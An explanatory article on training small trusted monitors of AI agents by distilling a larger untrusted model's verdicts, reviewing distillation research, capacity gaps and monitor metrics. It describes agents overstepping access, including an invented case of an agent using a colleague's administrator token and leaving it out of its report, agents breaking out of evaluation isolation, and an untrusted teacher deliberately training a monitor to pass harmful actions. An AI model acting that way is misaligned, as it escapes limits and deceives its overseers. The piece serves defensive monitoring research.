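# Training small trusted monitors on the judgments of much larger untrusted models

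## What a small trusted monitor is and why it would learn from a larger model

A monitor is an AI model that reads another model's inputs, outputs or actions and returns a score for how likely they are to be harmful. The models it watches are mostly agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs, often for hours without a person watching. Agents sometimes do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

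Commercial products already rely on monitors to stop risky actions. In August 2026 Anthropic began making a monitor the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, where it can block an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares that monitor with the people it replaces. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one planted dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the monitor stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The gap between the testers and the monitor is very large, though the testers may have been more careless than usual because they were working in a study environment and not on their own code.

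*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) calls a model untrusted if it is capable enough that nobody can rule out strategic misalignment, meaning that it has aims that conflict with its developers' and hides them during testing. Such a model remains untrusted even if it passes every test. A trusted model is one whose developers are confident that it is not hiding such aims, usually because it is too weak to do so successfully. It can still be a poor judge. In AI control, the study of how to deploy an agent safely even if it tries to cause harm, developers use trusted monitors to pick out which of an untrusted agent's actions deserve a closer look.

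### Why not use the best model as the monitor

To judge a long transcript, a monitor has to follow what the agent did, work out what the user had permitted, and notice the one step in two hundred that does not fit. Large models are best at this, but the definition of "trusted" excludes them. If an agent has hidden aims, a monitor of similar size and origin might share them, and its scores would then be least reliable when the agent acts on those aims.

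The other obstacle is the amount of computing power that monitoring needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", meaning the compute used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. The overhead is this high even though the system already saves compute by running lightweight detectors on every token (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and passing only what they flag to investigators that use more compute.

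In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke out of their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors were not running on those evaluations, and that they would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach if they had been.

Ferrao and Kumar also list what different monitors cost. Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model that reasons in writing before it answers, costs about $95 per 1,000 transcripts. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, costs 28 cents per 1,000 when it returns only a probability. For a million transcripts, that is roughly $95,000 against $280. Part of the difference comes from the written reasoning rather than the model's size, but few developers would pay the higher price to check every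 action of every agent.

Distillation can avoid both obstacles. The developer runs a large model, the teacher, over a fixed collection of transcripts and stores its outputs, then trains a small model, the student, to reproduce them. The developer deploys only the student as a monitor, and so pays for the teacher once. Kimi K3, the teacher that Ferrao and Kumar used, costs about $25 per 1,000 transcripts, or roughly $220 for a training set of 8,688 if the transcripts are of similar length. The teacher also has no contact with the live agent, and people can inspect its stored outputs before any training starts.

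The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. In one of its experiments, a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Some of that improvement may have come from reduced overfitting rather than from the large network's knowledge, because the small network had no protection against overfitting in the first run and matching a smoother target provides some. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that attributes part of the benefit of distillation to this effect.

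### Three kinds of training target

What the student learns depends on what the teacher provides. In an invented transcript, a user asks an agent to find out why a nightly sales report has stopped arriving. The agent sees in the log that the report's account can no longer read one table. It searches the machine for other credentials, finds an administrator's token in a colleague's settings file, reruns the report with that token, and tells the user that the report is working again. The teacher could give the student its judgment of this transcript in any of the following forms.

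| Target | What the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Hard label | Harmful |
| Soft target | Harmful 0.80, benign 0.20 |
| Rationale | "The agent lacked access to one table and used a colleague's administrator token to get it. It may have meant well: the user wanted the report back, and the agent changed no data. But nobody had approved the use of that token, and the agent left it out of its summary. Score: 8 out of 10." |

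A hard label gives only the verdict, which carries at most one bit of information when there are two possible verdicts. Suppose that in a second transcript the agent posts the whole customer database on a public website. That transcript gets the same label, so the student can't learn from the two labels that only the first case is debatable.

A soft target adds the teacher's confidence: 0.80 for the borrowed token, perhaps 0.99 for the database. The effect on training is easy to follow in symbols. Let $p$ be the target and $s$ the student's own probability of harm. The usual loss is

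$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log s - (1-p)\log(1-s),$$

and its slope with respect to the student's raw score (the log-odds of harm) is simply $s - p$. A student that already gives the token case 0.80 has nothing left to correct under the soft target. Under the hard label, where $p = 1$, training keeps pushing it towards certainty.

Fang and colleagues trace the statistical advantage of soft targets over hard labels to variance. Suppose that 80% of a group of transcripts that look alike to the student are harmful. If the training set includes five of them with correct hard labels, there is about a one-in-three chance ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) that all five are labelled harmful, and the student will then learn that such transcripts are always harmful. A teacher that gives a probability of 0.80 each time removes this noise. One that gives 0.99 each time also removes it but introduces a consistent error.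 In Fang and colleagues' analysis, the best teacher is therefore the one whose probabilities are closest to the true frequencies, which is not always the most accurate one.

Soft targets help monitors less than they help many other classifiers. In the classic examples, most of the extra information comes from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues point out that an image model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and from those small probabilities the student learns which things resemble each other. They also trained a student on digits with every 3 removed. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 is like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits. When the only labels are harmful and benign, each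 example has just one wrong answer, and since the two probabilities sum to one, the teacher supplies a single number.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, measured how much this matters. They sorted images of ten kinds of object into two groups of five kinds each and trained a small network to tell the groups apart. It reached 89.1% accuracy with hard labels and 90.1% with the teacher's soft targets. When the teacher also divided each group into five subclasses, learned without subclass labels, and the student was trained to match them, the gain over hard labels rose from 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points. The teacher's probabilities for the two groups therefore helped the student, but the more detailed targets more than doubled the gain.

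A rationale is one way to supply more detail. In the invented example, it identifies the step that mattered (the token), gives the rule that the agent broke (nobody had approved its use), and includes the best innocent reading. The student would otherwise have to infer all this from many labelled cases. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on short language and arithmetic problems. They trained small models both to predict the label and to write the teacher's rationale, adding the losses for the two tasks together. On one dataset, a model with 220 million parameters did better when trained with rationales on an eighth of the examples than when trained with labels alone on all of them. Because a prefix selected the task, the student did not need to write a rationale when it was used.

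These figures are weak evidence about monitors, because short puzzles are very different from agent transcripts of ten thousand tokens. And some monitors do write their reasoning before every score, which is slow. Ferrao and Kumar found that their base models took about ten times as long per transcript on the same hardware when writing a rationale first.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags. Because harmful actions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

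Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 benign actions), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Harmful actions may be even rarer than a hundred in a million. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months and that about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from OpenAI's own tests, and no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert.

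Anthropic measured this trade-off in its production monitor, which has two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Both stages together flagged 0.4% of benign actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. Applied to the million actions above, the first stage alone would catch 93 harmful actions and raise about 85,000 false alarms, while the full system would catch 83 and raise about 4,000. The 17% comes from only 52 real incidents, so the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

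The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent usually tries another route, and the system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If every alarm goes to a human reviewer, 10,000 false ones are a serious problem, and the reviewer's attention may fade as the testers' did after fifty prompts.

Researchers who compare monitors want one number that does not depend on anybody's choice of threshold. The one that recurs in this literature is pAUROC@20, the average share of harmful cases that a monitor catches over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. If $\mathrm{TPR}(u)$ is the share caught at false-positive rate $u$, then

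$$\mathrm{pAUROC@20} = \frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2}\mathrm{TPR}(u)\,du.$$

A hypothetical monitor catches 60% of harmful cases at false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, and 80% from 10 to 20%. The area under its curve is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.14$, and dividing by 0.2 gives a score of 0.7. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that guesses at random flags harmful and benign cases at the same rate, so $\mathrm{TPR}(u) = u$ and its score is 0.1.

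On this scale, Claude Opus 4.6, the expensive model in the price comparison, averages 0.942 over six benchmarks. Qwen3.5-4B, the cheap one, averages 0.618 before any training as a monitor, so distillation would have to close a gap of 0.324.

Most of the range that pAUROC@20 averages over is useless in practice, since no one would run a monitor that flags 15% of harmless actions. A monitor that caught nothing below a false-positive rate of 1%, and 74% of harmful cases from there on, would also score 0.7. The ranking of real monitors can also depend on the false-positive rate. Ferrao and Kumar scored two commercial models that return a probability without writing any text, Drex Max and Microsoft-Decision-1. Drex Max leads by 0.830 to 0.751 on pAUROC@20, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches slightly fewer harmful cases, 56.6% against 58.8%. Rates much below 1% are hard to measure because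 the six benchmarks contain between 50 and 750 benign transcripts each, and a rate of 0.009% means one false alarm in about 11,000.

### What could go wrong between teacher and student

The small model may be unable to represent the teacher's judgment. Hinton and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they shrank their student to 30 units per layer. The student learned best when the teacher's output gave less weight to the least likely answers, which suggests that a very small student learns better without some of the information the teacher provides. Other researchers have found a capacity gap, where beyond some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student. In the case of the borrowed token, the teacher's verdict may rest on a chain of inference about who had permitted what, and a monitor with four billion parameters may be unable to follow that chain no matter how many verdicts it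 is trained on.

A student that agrees with its teacher on every training transcript may still have learned something simpler than the teacher's judgment. It could have learned only that searching for credentials is bad, which would be enough to judge the sales report case correctly but not to catch an agent that quietly weakens a firewall. Only tests on out-of-distribution cases, from settings not in the training data, can show which it learned. These are also the tests that matter for deployment, because nobody can collect examples in advance of everything an agent might do.

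The student can also learn the teacher's errors. If the teacher excuses the use of a borrowed token whenever the user ends up happy, the student is trained to do the same. An untrusted teacher might make such errors deliberately, and a student can sometimes acquire a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. The student can then give low scores to the harmful actions its teacher would have let through, without hiding anything or having any aims. The usual argument for trusting a small model, that it is too weak to hide aims of its own, therefore offers little protection here.

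## When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Researchers first documented the capacity gap in image classifiers. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained an 18-layer network to imitate teachers with 18, 34 and 50 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deeper teachers were better, with error rates of 30.2%, 26.7% and 23.9%. But their students got slightly worse as the teachers got deeper, at 30.6%, 30.8% and 31.0%, and all did worse than the same network trained with no teacher (30.2%). Students also copied the largest teachers least faithfully. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, one student disagreed with its teacher on 4.05% of test images when the teacher was three times as wide as the student, and on 4.81% when it was eight times as wide. Results conflict on whether it helps to put a mid-sized network between teacher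 and student. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, distilled a large teacher into a "teacher assistant" and the assistant into the student, and reported that an assistant of any intermediate size improved the result. Cho and Hariharan tried the same thing and got almost the same result as distilling directly from the large network, but they did get better students by stopping the teacher's training early.

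### A formula for the gap

The ImageNet students differ by less than half a percentage point, and image classifiers are very different from the language models that serve as monitors. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students' only targets were the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

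Cross-entropy loss on real text measured the quality of both teacher and student. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.45 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 8.6% ($e^{-2.45}$).

Improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, after which the student got worse. The mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, meanwhile, grew with every improvement in the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs that captures both effects:

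$$L_S = L_T + K \cdot R \cdot H$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. The product of $K$, $R$ and $H$ is a penalty for imperfect copying.

The factor $K = (A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'})^{\gamma'}$ depends on the student's parameter count, $N_S$, and the number of tokens it trains on, $D_S$. It shrinks as either grows, because a larger or longer-trained student copies the teacher better.

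The factor $R = (1 + r^{1/f_1})^{-c_1 f_1}$, with $r = L_T / (d_1 \widetilde{L}_S)$, depends on the ratio of the teacher's loss $L_T$ to $\widetilde{L}_S$, the loss that the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens of real text. If the teacher's loss is more than $d_1 = 1.315$ times $\widetilde{L}_S$, the factor is practically zero, and the student copies the teacher almost perfectly and ends up with the same poor loss. As the teacher improves, the factor rises towards 1.

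The factor $H = L_T^{-c_0}$ keeps growing as the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher is always harder to copy.

The other fitted values are $c_0 = 2.549$, $c_1 = 522.6$, $f_1 = 0.090$, $A' = 2243$, $B' = 24181$, $\alpha' = 0.321$, $\beta' = 0.637$ and $\gamma' = 0.764$. These values give the results below for a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens. The teacher sizes come from the same paper's formula for ordinary training and assume 20 training tokens per parameter.

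| Teacher's loss | Approximate teacher size | Copying penalty | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.9 billion parameters | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 2.4 billion | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 7.8 billion | 0.47 | 2.47 |

When the teacher's loss drops from 2.4 to 2.2, better targets lower the student's loss by 0.20 and the larger penalty raises it by 0.17, so the student improves by 0.03. When the teacher's loss drops from 2.2 to 2.0, the targets lower the student's loss by another 0.20, but the penalty raises it by 0.22, so the student gets worse by 0.02. The student does best when a small improvement in the teacher increases the penalty by as much as it lowers the teacher's loss, which for this student happens at a teacher loss of about 2.2.

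The rise from 2.45 to 2.47 is less than 1% of the loss, and the formula's predictions can be off by up to about 1%, so the example shows how the formula works but doesn't prove that this particular student would do worse. The measured curves are better evidence, since several of them bend upwards. The formula doesn't explain the bend, because Busbridge and colleagues required any acceptable formula to produce the capacity gap and then chose a shape that could.

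### Why size is the wrong thing to look at

A mid-sized teacher with a normal amount of training, a large one that stopped early, and a small one that trained for a very long time can all reach a loss of 2.2. To test whether these differences matter to the student, Busbridge and colleagues trained students of four sizes, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, on teachers that varied in both size and training data. When they plotted each student's loss against its teacher's loss, the points fell on a smooth curve. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

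This fits Cho and Hariharan's finding that a student improved when they stopped its teacher's training early, which made the teacher weaker but no smaller. It also means that a developer can't avoid the gap by choosing a compact teacher that performs as well as a large one, although the compact teacher would be cheaper to run.

The gap is a difference in learning capacity, which covers both the functions a model can represent and how well training can find them. Busbridge and colleagues use a proof about a much simpler kind of learner to explain how such a difference can hurt the student. In the proof, the correct answer is a weighted sum of features. The teacher can use more features than the student, and both have a limit on the overall size of their weights.

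Suppose the correct weight on each of three features is 3, the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of squares) can be at most 4, and the student can use only the first feature. A teacher that also uses only the first feature gives it the full weight of 3, and the student copies that correctly. A teacher that uses all three features would need a length of about 5.2, so it scales every weight down to about 2.3 to stay within the limit. This teacher is far more accurate overall, but the student can copy only its first weight and ends up with 2.3 instead of 3, because the teacher used part of its capacity on features the student can't use.

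The same paper shows the effect in an experiment with small neural networks. The network receives eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, with one position marked. If the marked digit is 0, the correct answer is the marked position. If it is 1 or 2, the network has to find another position that holds the same digit, which is harder. For a student of moderate size, accuracy rose as the teacher grew and then fell again. The student's accuracy also rose and then fell when Busbridge and colleagues kept the teacher's size fixed and increased its training data. They got this pattern only when the problem included both easy and hard cases.

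Monitoring certainly has both easy and hard cases. Any small model can learn that wiping a production database is harmful, while a case like the borrowed administrator's token depends on who had permitted what. It is less clear whether the rest of the explanation applies. It requires a teacher whose skill on hard cases makes it slightly worse on easy ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of a large language model judging transcripts.

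### When ordinary training wins

Distillation speeds up learning, but it doesn't enlarge the set of functions the student can represent. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough tokens or computing power, ordinary training on real text always catches up with distillation. With unlimited data, distillation reaches the same loss as ordinary training only if the developer picks exactly the right teacher. Any other teacher leaves the student with a higher loss, either because the teacher is too weak or because of the capacity gap.

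If a developer has to train the teacher first and wants only one student from it, training the student directly is a better use of the computing power. Distillation is the better choice when a suitable teacher already exists, or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size.

Larger students also need better teachers. In Busbridge and colleagues' runs with 20 training tokens per parameter, the 198-million-parameter student beat ordinary training with every teacher, but the 1.82-billion-parameter student beat it only with teachers trained on the largest of the four compute budgets.

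Developers of monitors are usually in the situation that favours distillation. The teacher already exists, because companies train large models for other reasons. Training without a teacher would require many transcripts correctly labelled as harmful or harmless. These are hard to get because serious incidents are rare and, unlike ordinary text, which already contains the next token a model must predict, an agent's transcript doesn't include a reliable verdict. Most developers may therefore never have enough true labels to do better than they would with a teacher's judgments, unless they can create harmful transcripts on purpose and know which ones they are.

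### Two studies of written reasoning

In the experiments above, students trained on the teacher's probability for every possible token. Developers who distil written reasoning often don't have these probabilities, because many commercial models don't provide them. The student then trains only on the text the teacher wrote, as if it were any other document. A monitor that learns to write rationales would usually learn this way.

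Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for a capacity gap under these conditions. They trained ten students on worked solutions to 7,500 maths problems. One copy of each student learned from a teacher with 72 billion parameters and another from a teacher with 3 billion. Both teachers were from the Qwen2.5 family of open models. The scores below are averages over five maths tests.

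| Student | Score with the 72B teacher | Score with the 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The three students missing from the table, all with 8 billion parameters or more, also did better with the large teacher. On these averages, only the three smallest students did worse with it, although Li and colleagues describe the problem as affecting models of up to 3 billion parameters. The evidence is thin for the 1.5B student, whose average was 0.8 points lower with the large teacher. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems, so solving one more of them raises the average by about 0.7 points.

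The length of the reasoning made a clearer difference. Li and colleagues compared a teacher that writes short solutions with one of the same size that writes long solutions, which often revisit and correct earlier steps. All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse with the long solutions, by 0.6 to 7.1 points, while all five larger students did better, by 1.7 to 13.7 points.

Two further findings in the paper suggest why. After training on long solutions or on those of the large teacher, the words whose likelihood shifted most were stylistic ones, such as "wait" and "but". A small student may therefore copy the style of careful reasoning without learning to reason carefully. Also, a 1.5B model that specialised in maths had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size, which agrees with Busbridge and colleagues that size is only part of what makes a teacher hard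 to learn from. Li and colleagues' remedy was to mix one part long solutions with four parts short ones. The 3B Qwen student then scored 45.9, compared with 40.3 when trained on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones alone.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found that these experiments lacked a baseline. Li and colleagues had compared students only after distillation, so their results couldn't show whether distillation had helped. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiments with the published code and data, and also tested each student before training. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the comparison between teachers largely measured how much harm each one did.

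They do not establish the cause. The students were recent models that already reasoned fairly well, and imitating others' solutions may have overwritten some of that skill. Consistent with this, students whose parameters received fewer updates lost less. Kajitsuka and colleagues also report that one earlier remedy for the capacity gap had seemed to work largely because its training settings led to fewer updates. The benefit of mixing long and short solutions may need to be checked for the same effect.

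They also object to how Li and colleagues filtered the data, keeping only the problems that both teachers had solved to isolate the quality of the teachers' reasoning. That is a sensible control for studying the capacity gap, but it removes the main benefit of a stronger teacher in practice, which is correct solutions to problems that the weaker one can't solve. Some of the students were also larger than their teachers, which makes little sense if the purpose of distillation is to get a cheap model.

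Kajitsuka and colleagues ran their own test on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks such as sorting words, closing brackets in the right order and tracking objects as people swap them. They kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Each teacher contributed all its correct solutions, and every student was smaller than its teacher. One comparison was between teachers with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the other was between short and long reasoning.

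Distillation reliably improved the students on 11 of the 15 tasks in the comparison of teacher sizes, and on 10 in the comparison of reasoning lengths. Kajitsuka and colleagues checked those tasks for the pattern a capacity gap should produce, in which the less capable teacher does better with the smallest students and its lead shrinks or reverses as the students grow. They found it in 8 of the 11 tasks for teacher size and 2 of the 10 for reasoning length.

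Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the gap "does not consistently dominate". That seems right for reasoning length, and it challenges Li and colleagues' clearest result. The conclusion seems weaker for teacher size, where the gap appeared in 8 of 11 cases. But the results are noisy. Each task has only about 100 test questions, so a student that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and most results come from a single training run. Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that noise would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it. That is only partly convincing, because if two teachers were equally good for the smallest student, chance alone would put the weaker model ahead about half the time. When they repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap held up across the seeds.

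They advise developers to check first that distillation improves the student. If it does, and one candidate teacher is much better than the other, developers should use the better one. If the teachers are similarly good, developers can choose between them based on cost and the length of their reasoning.

The preference for the better teacher comes mainly from two tasks, word sorting and bracket closing, in which the teachers differed a lot. On these tasks, the stronger teacher's students were as good as or better than the weaker teacher's at every size. But the stronger teacher had also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and most of the advantage disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both teachers' students the same problems. The stronger teacher had helped by providing more examples, and its reasoning on the problems both teachers could solve was not noticeably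 better to learn from.

### How much carries over to a yes-or-no verdict

Very little of this evidence concerns binary verdicts. The closest of the 15 tasks is Formal Fallacies, in which the model decides whether an argument is valid. Distillation didn't reliably help there in either comparison, and the stronger teacher had no consistent advantage even though it was considerably better at the task. This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to distil judgment, but it comes from one task with about 100 test questions.

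Predicting text and judging transcripts differ most obviously in how much the student has to copy. Busbridge and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, so the student had to match 32,168 probabilities at every position. A monitor's teacher gives one number for a whole transcript. A student that can't reproduce thousands of small probabilities may have no trouble reproducing that number, provided it can work out what the number depends on.

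Some explanations of the capacity gap don't apply when the teacher outputs only one number. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, found that larger image classifiers spread probability more evenly over the wrong answers, so their students learn less about which classes resemble each other. If this were the whole cause, monitors would have no capacity gap, because their verdicts have only one wrong answer.

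Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Disitllation*, trace the gap between teacher and student to confidence. A large network can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain of answers it already gets right, but trying to match that certainty hurts a small student's performance. They rescaled the raw scores of teacher and student to the same overall magnitude before comparing them. On an image classification test with 100 classes, this improved on standard distillation by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points in five pairings of teacher and student.

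The evidence on confidence is mixed. Cho and Hariharan considered one version of the idea, that a very confident teacher's probabilities become almost as uninformative as hard labels. But when they softened the probabilities, larger teachers still produced worse students. Guo and colleagues' remedy would also be useless for a monitor that outputs a single log-odds score, because removing the score's magnitude leaves only its sign, which is a hard label.

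Wrong confidence may do less harm to a monitor than to a model that predicts text. Suppose a student gives 0.7 wherever its teacher gives 0.9, and 0.3 wherever its teacher gives 0.1. Its loss is much higher than if it matched the teacher's scores, but it ranks the transcripts in the same order, so its pAUROC@20 is identical to the teacher's and a developer can choose a lower threshold. Part of the capacity gap that researchers measure as loss would therefore not show up in a monitor's performance.

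The exception is when errors in confidence change the ranking of examples near the threshold. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student with 198 million parameters differed most from its teacher where the teacher was most confident. A monitor with a low false-positive rate has its threshold among the highest scores, so a student's errors in that range are a problem.

One of their findings applies more directly to monitors. They trained some students on only the teacher's most likely token, which is the text-prediction equivalent of a hard label. Those students became overconfident when measured against real text, and training on more tokens made this worse. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities had confidence that closely matched their accuracy. A monitor trained on hard labels would probably become overconfident in the same way, and training it on more transcripts would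 not fix that.

The hard cases remain the most serious worry. Suppose an agent uses an administrator's token in two transcripts, but the user gave permission in only one of them, two hundred steps earlier. A strong teacher takes the permission into account and assigns that transcript a 0.05 probability of harm and the other 0.95. A weaker teacher does not, and assigns 0.5 to both. If the student can't connect the permission to the later action, it can't distinguish the transcripts, so it minimises its loss by predicting the average of its teacher's scores, which is 0.5 with either teacher. On this reasoning, a stronger teacher neither helps nor harms the student on such cases, as long as there are enough of them. If there are only a handful, the strong teacher may happen to give them all the same extreme score and so teach the student a false rule, as hard labels can.

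For text, however, Busbridge and colleagues' formula predicts that too strong a teacher makes the student worse even with unlimited data, so simple averaging doesn't fully describe how real networks learn. Experiments on monitors are needed to test whether the same thing happens when networks learn verdicts.

In Kajitsuka and colleagues' tests on written reasoning, stronger teachers helped mostly because they supplied more correct solutions. But a teacher that scores transcripts supplies the same number of examples however good it is, unless the developer knows the true verdicts and discards the teacher's mistakes. Without that filter, a better teacher can help only by making fewer mistakes. That may benefit monitors more than the student models in the maths tests, which never trained on wrong answers.

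The check Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend is cheap to run on a monitor. Using Claude Opus 4.6 as a second teacher to judge Ferrao and Kumar's 8,688 training transcripts would cost about $825 at the prices they list. A developer who is unsure which teacher to use can train the same small model on each teacher's verdicts, then compare both students with the original model on transcripts whose correct verdicts are known.

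## Small judges and safety filters trained on a larger model's verdicts

For several years, developers have been distilling judges and safety filters, which, like monitors, read a text and give a verdict on it. A judge reads a question and a chatbot's answers, then scores them or picks the better one, usually so that developers can compare chatbots. A safety filter reads a user's request and decides whether it is harmful. Researchers have tested many of these judges and filters on labels that did not come from the teacher.

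Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) provide an early example in *JudgeLM*. They collected pairs of answers that 11 open models had written to 100,000 questions, and had GPT-4 score both answers in each pair and explain the scores, which cost about $4,000. They then trained students with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on GPT-4's output.

On a separate set of 5,000 pairs, the 7B student agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time after training on 3,500 examples and 83.7% after training on 100,000. The 33B student reached 85.4% after training on only the 3,500 examples. Using the larger student therefore improved agreement more than training the 7B student on nearly thirty times as many verdicts, which is discouraging for monitors that have to stay small.

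Zhu and colleagues also tried having the 7B student write its explanation before the scores instead of after. Agreement barely changed (75.5% against 75.9%), so they kept the scores first, which lets a user skip the explanation and judge 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes instead of 50.

### How close the judges came to GPT-4

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared JudgeLM-7B and three other small judges with GPT-4 on tests that the judges' developers had built. The scores below are the percentage of verdicts that match the test's labels, except for Prometheus, where they are correlations with the labels.

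| Judge | Source of training labels | Source of test labels | Judge's score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM-7B | GPT-3.5 | People | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | People | People | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus-13B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.864 | 0.742 |

JudgeLM nearly matches GPT-4 and Prometheus beats it, but these are the two judges whose test labels came from GPT-4. GPT-4 scores below 100% on JudgeLM's test, probably because Huang and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 and Zhu and colleagues had corrected some labels by hand.

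PandaLM's test is a fairer comparison because its labels come from humans. Zhu and colleagues reported that JudgeLM-33B scored 75.2% on it and GPT-4 scored 66.5%, and concluded that a specialised student can surpass its teacher. The student may well have beaten the GPT-4 of the time. But the later version of GPT-4 scored 75.8% when Huang and colleagues tested it, about the same as JudgeLM-33B, and JudgeLM-7B scored 68.2%.

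### What the judges had learned

The small judges did much worse on tests that their developers had not built. LLMBar contains pairs of answers, one that follows the user's instruction and one that doesn't. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer is the more polished one. On the part called Neighbor, JudgeLM-7B chose correctly 23.1% of the time and GPT-4 64.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so JudgeLM-7B tended to prefer the polished wrong answers. The other three small judges scored 16.5% to 22.4%.

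The polish of the answers is only part of the explanation, because JudgeLM-7B also did badly on the part of LLMBar that has no such trap (62.0% against 93.5%). All four judges had trained on single questions and answers, and they also struggled with the multi-turn conversations in MT-Bench, scoring between 48.7% and 55.2% while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

They had also become worse at following instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their old output format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which often helps a general model, cut JudgeLM's score on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

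To find out what the judges relied on, Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each judge's training data. The first was Vicuna-7B, JudgeLM-7B's base model, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new output layer that could return only a class or a number. The third was DeBERTa, which is about twenty times smaller and cannot generate text. On JudgeLM's test they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test (31.7% against 47.6% for the text-writing Vicuna), probably because it accepts at most 512 tokens and many of the test items were longer.

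The three models also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 or more with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

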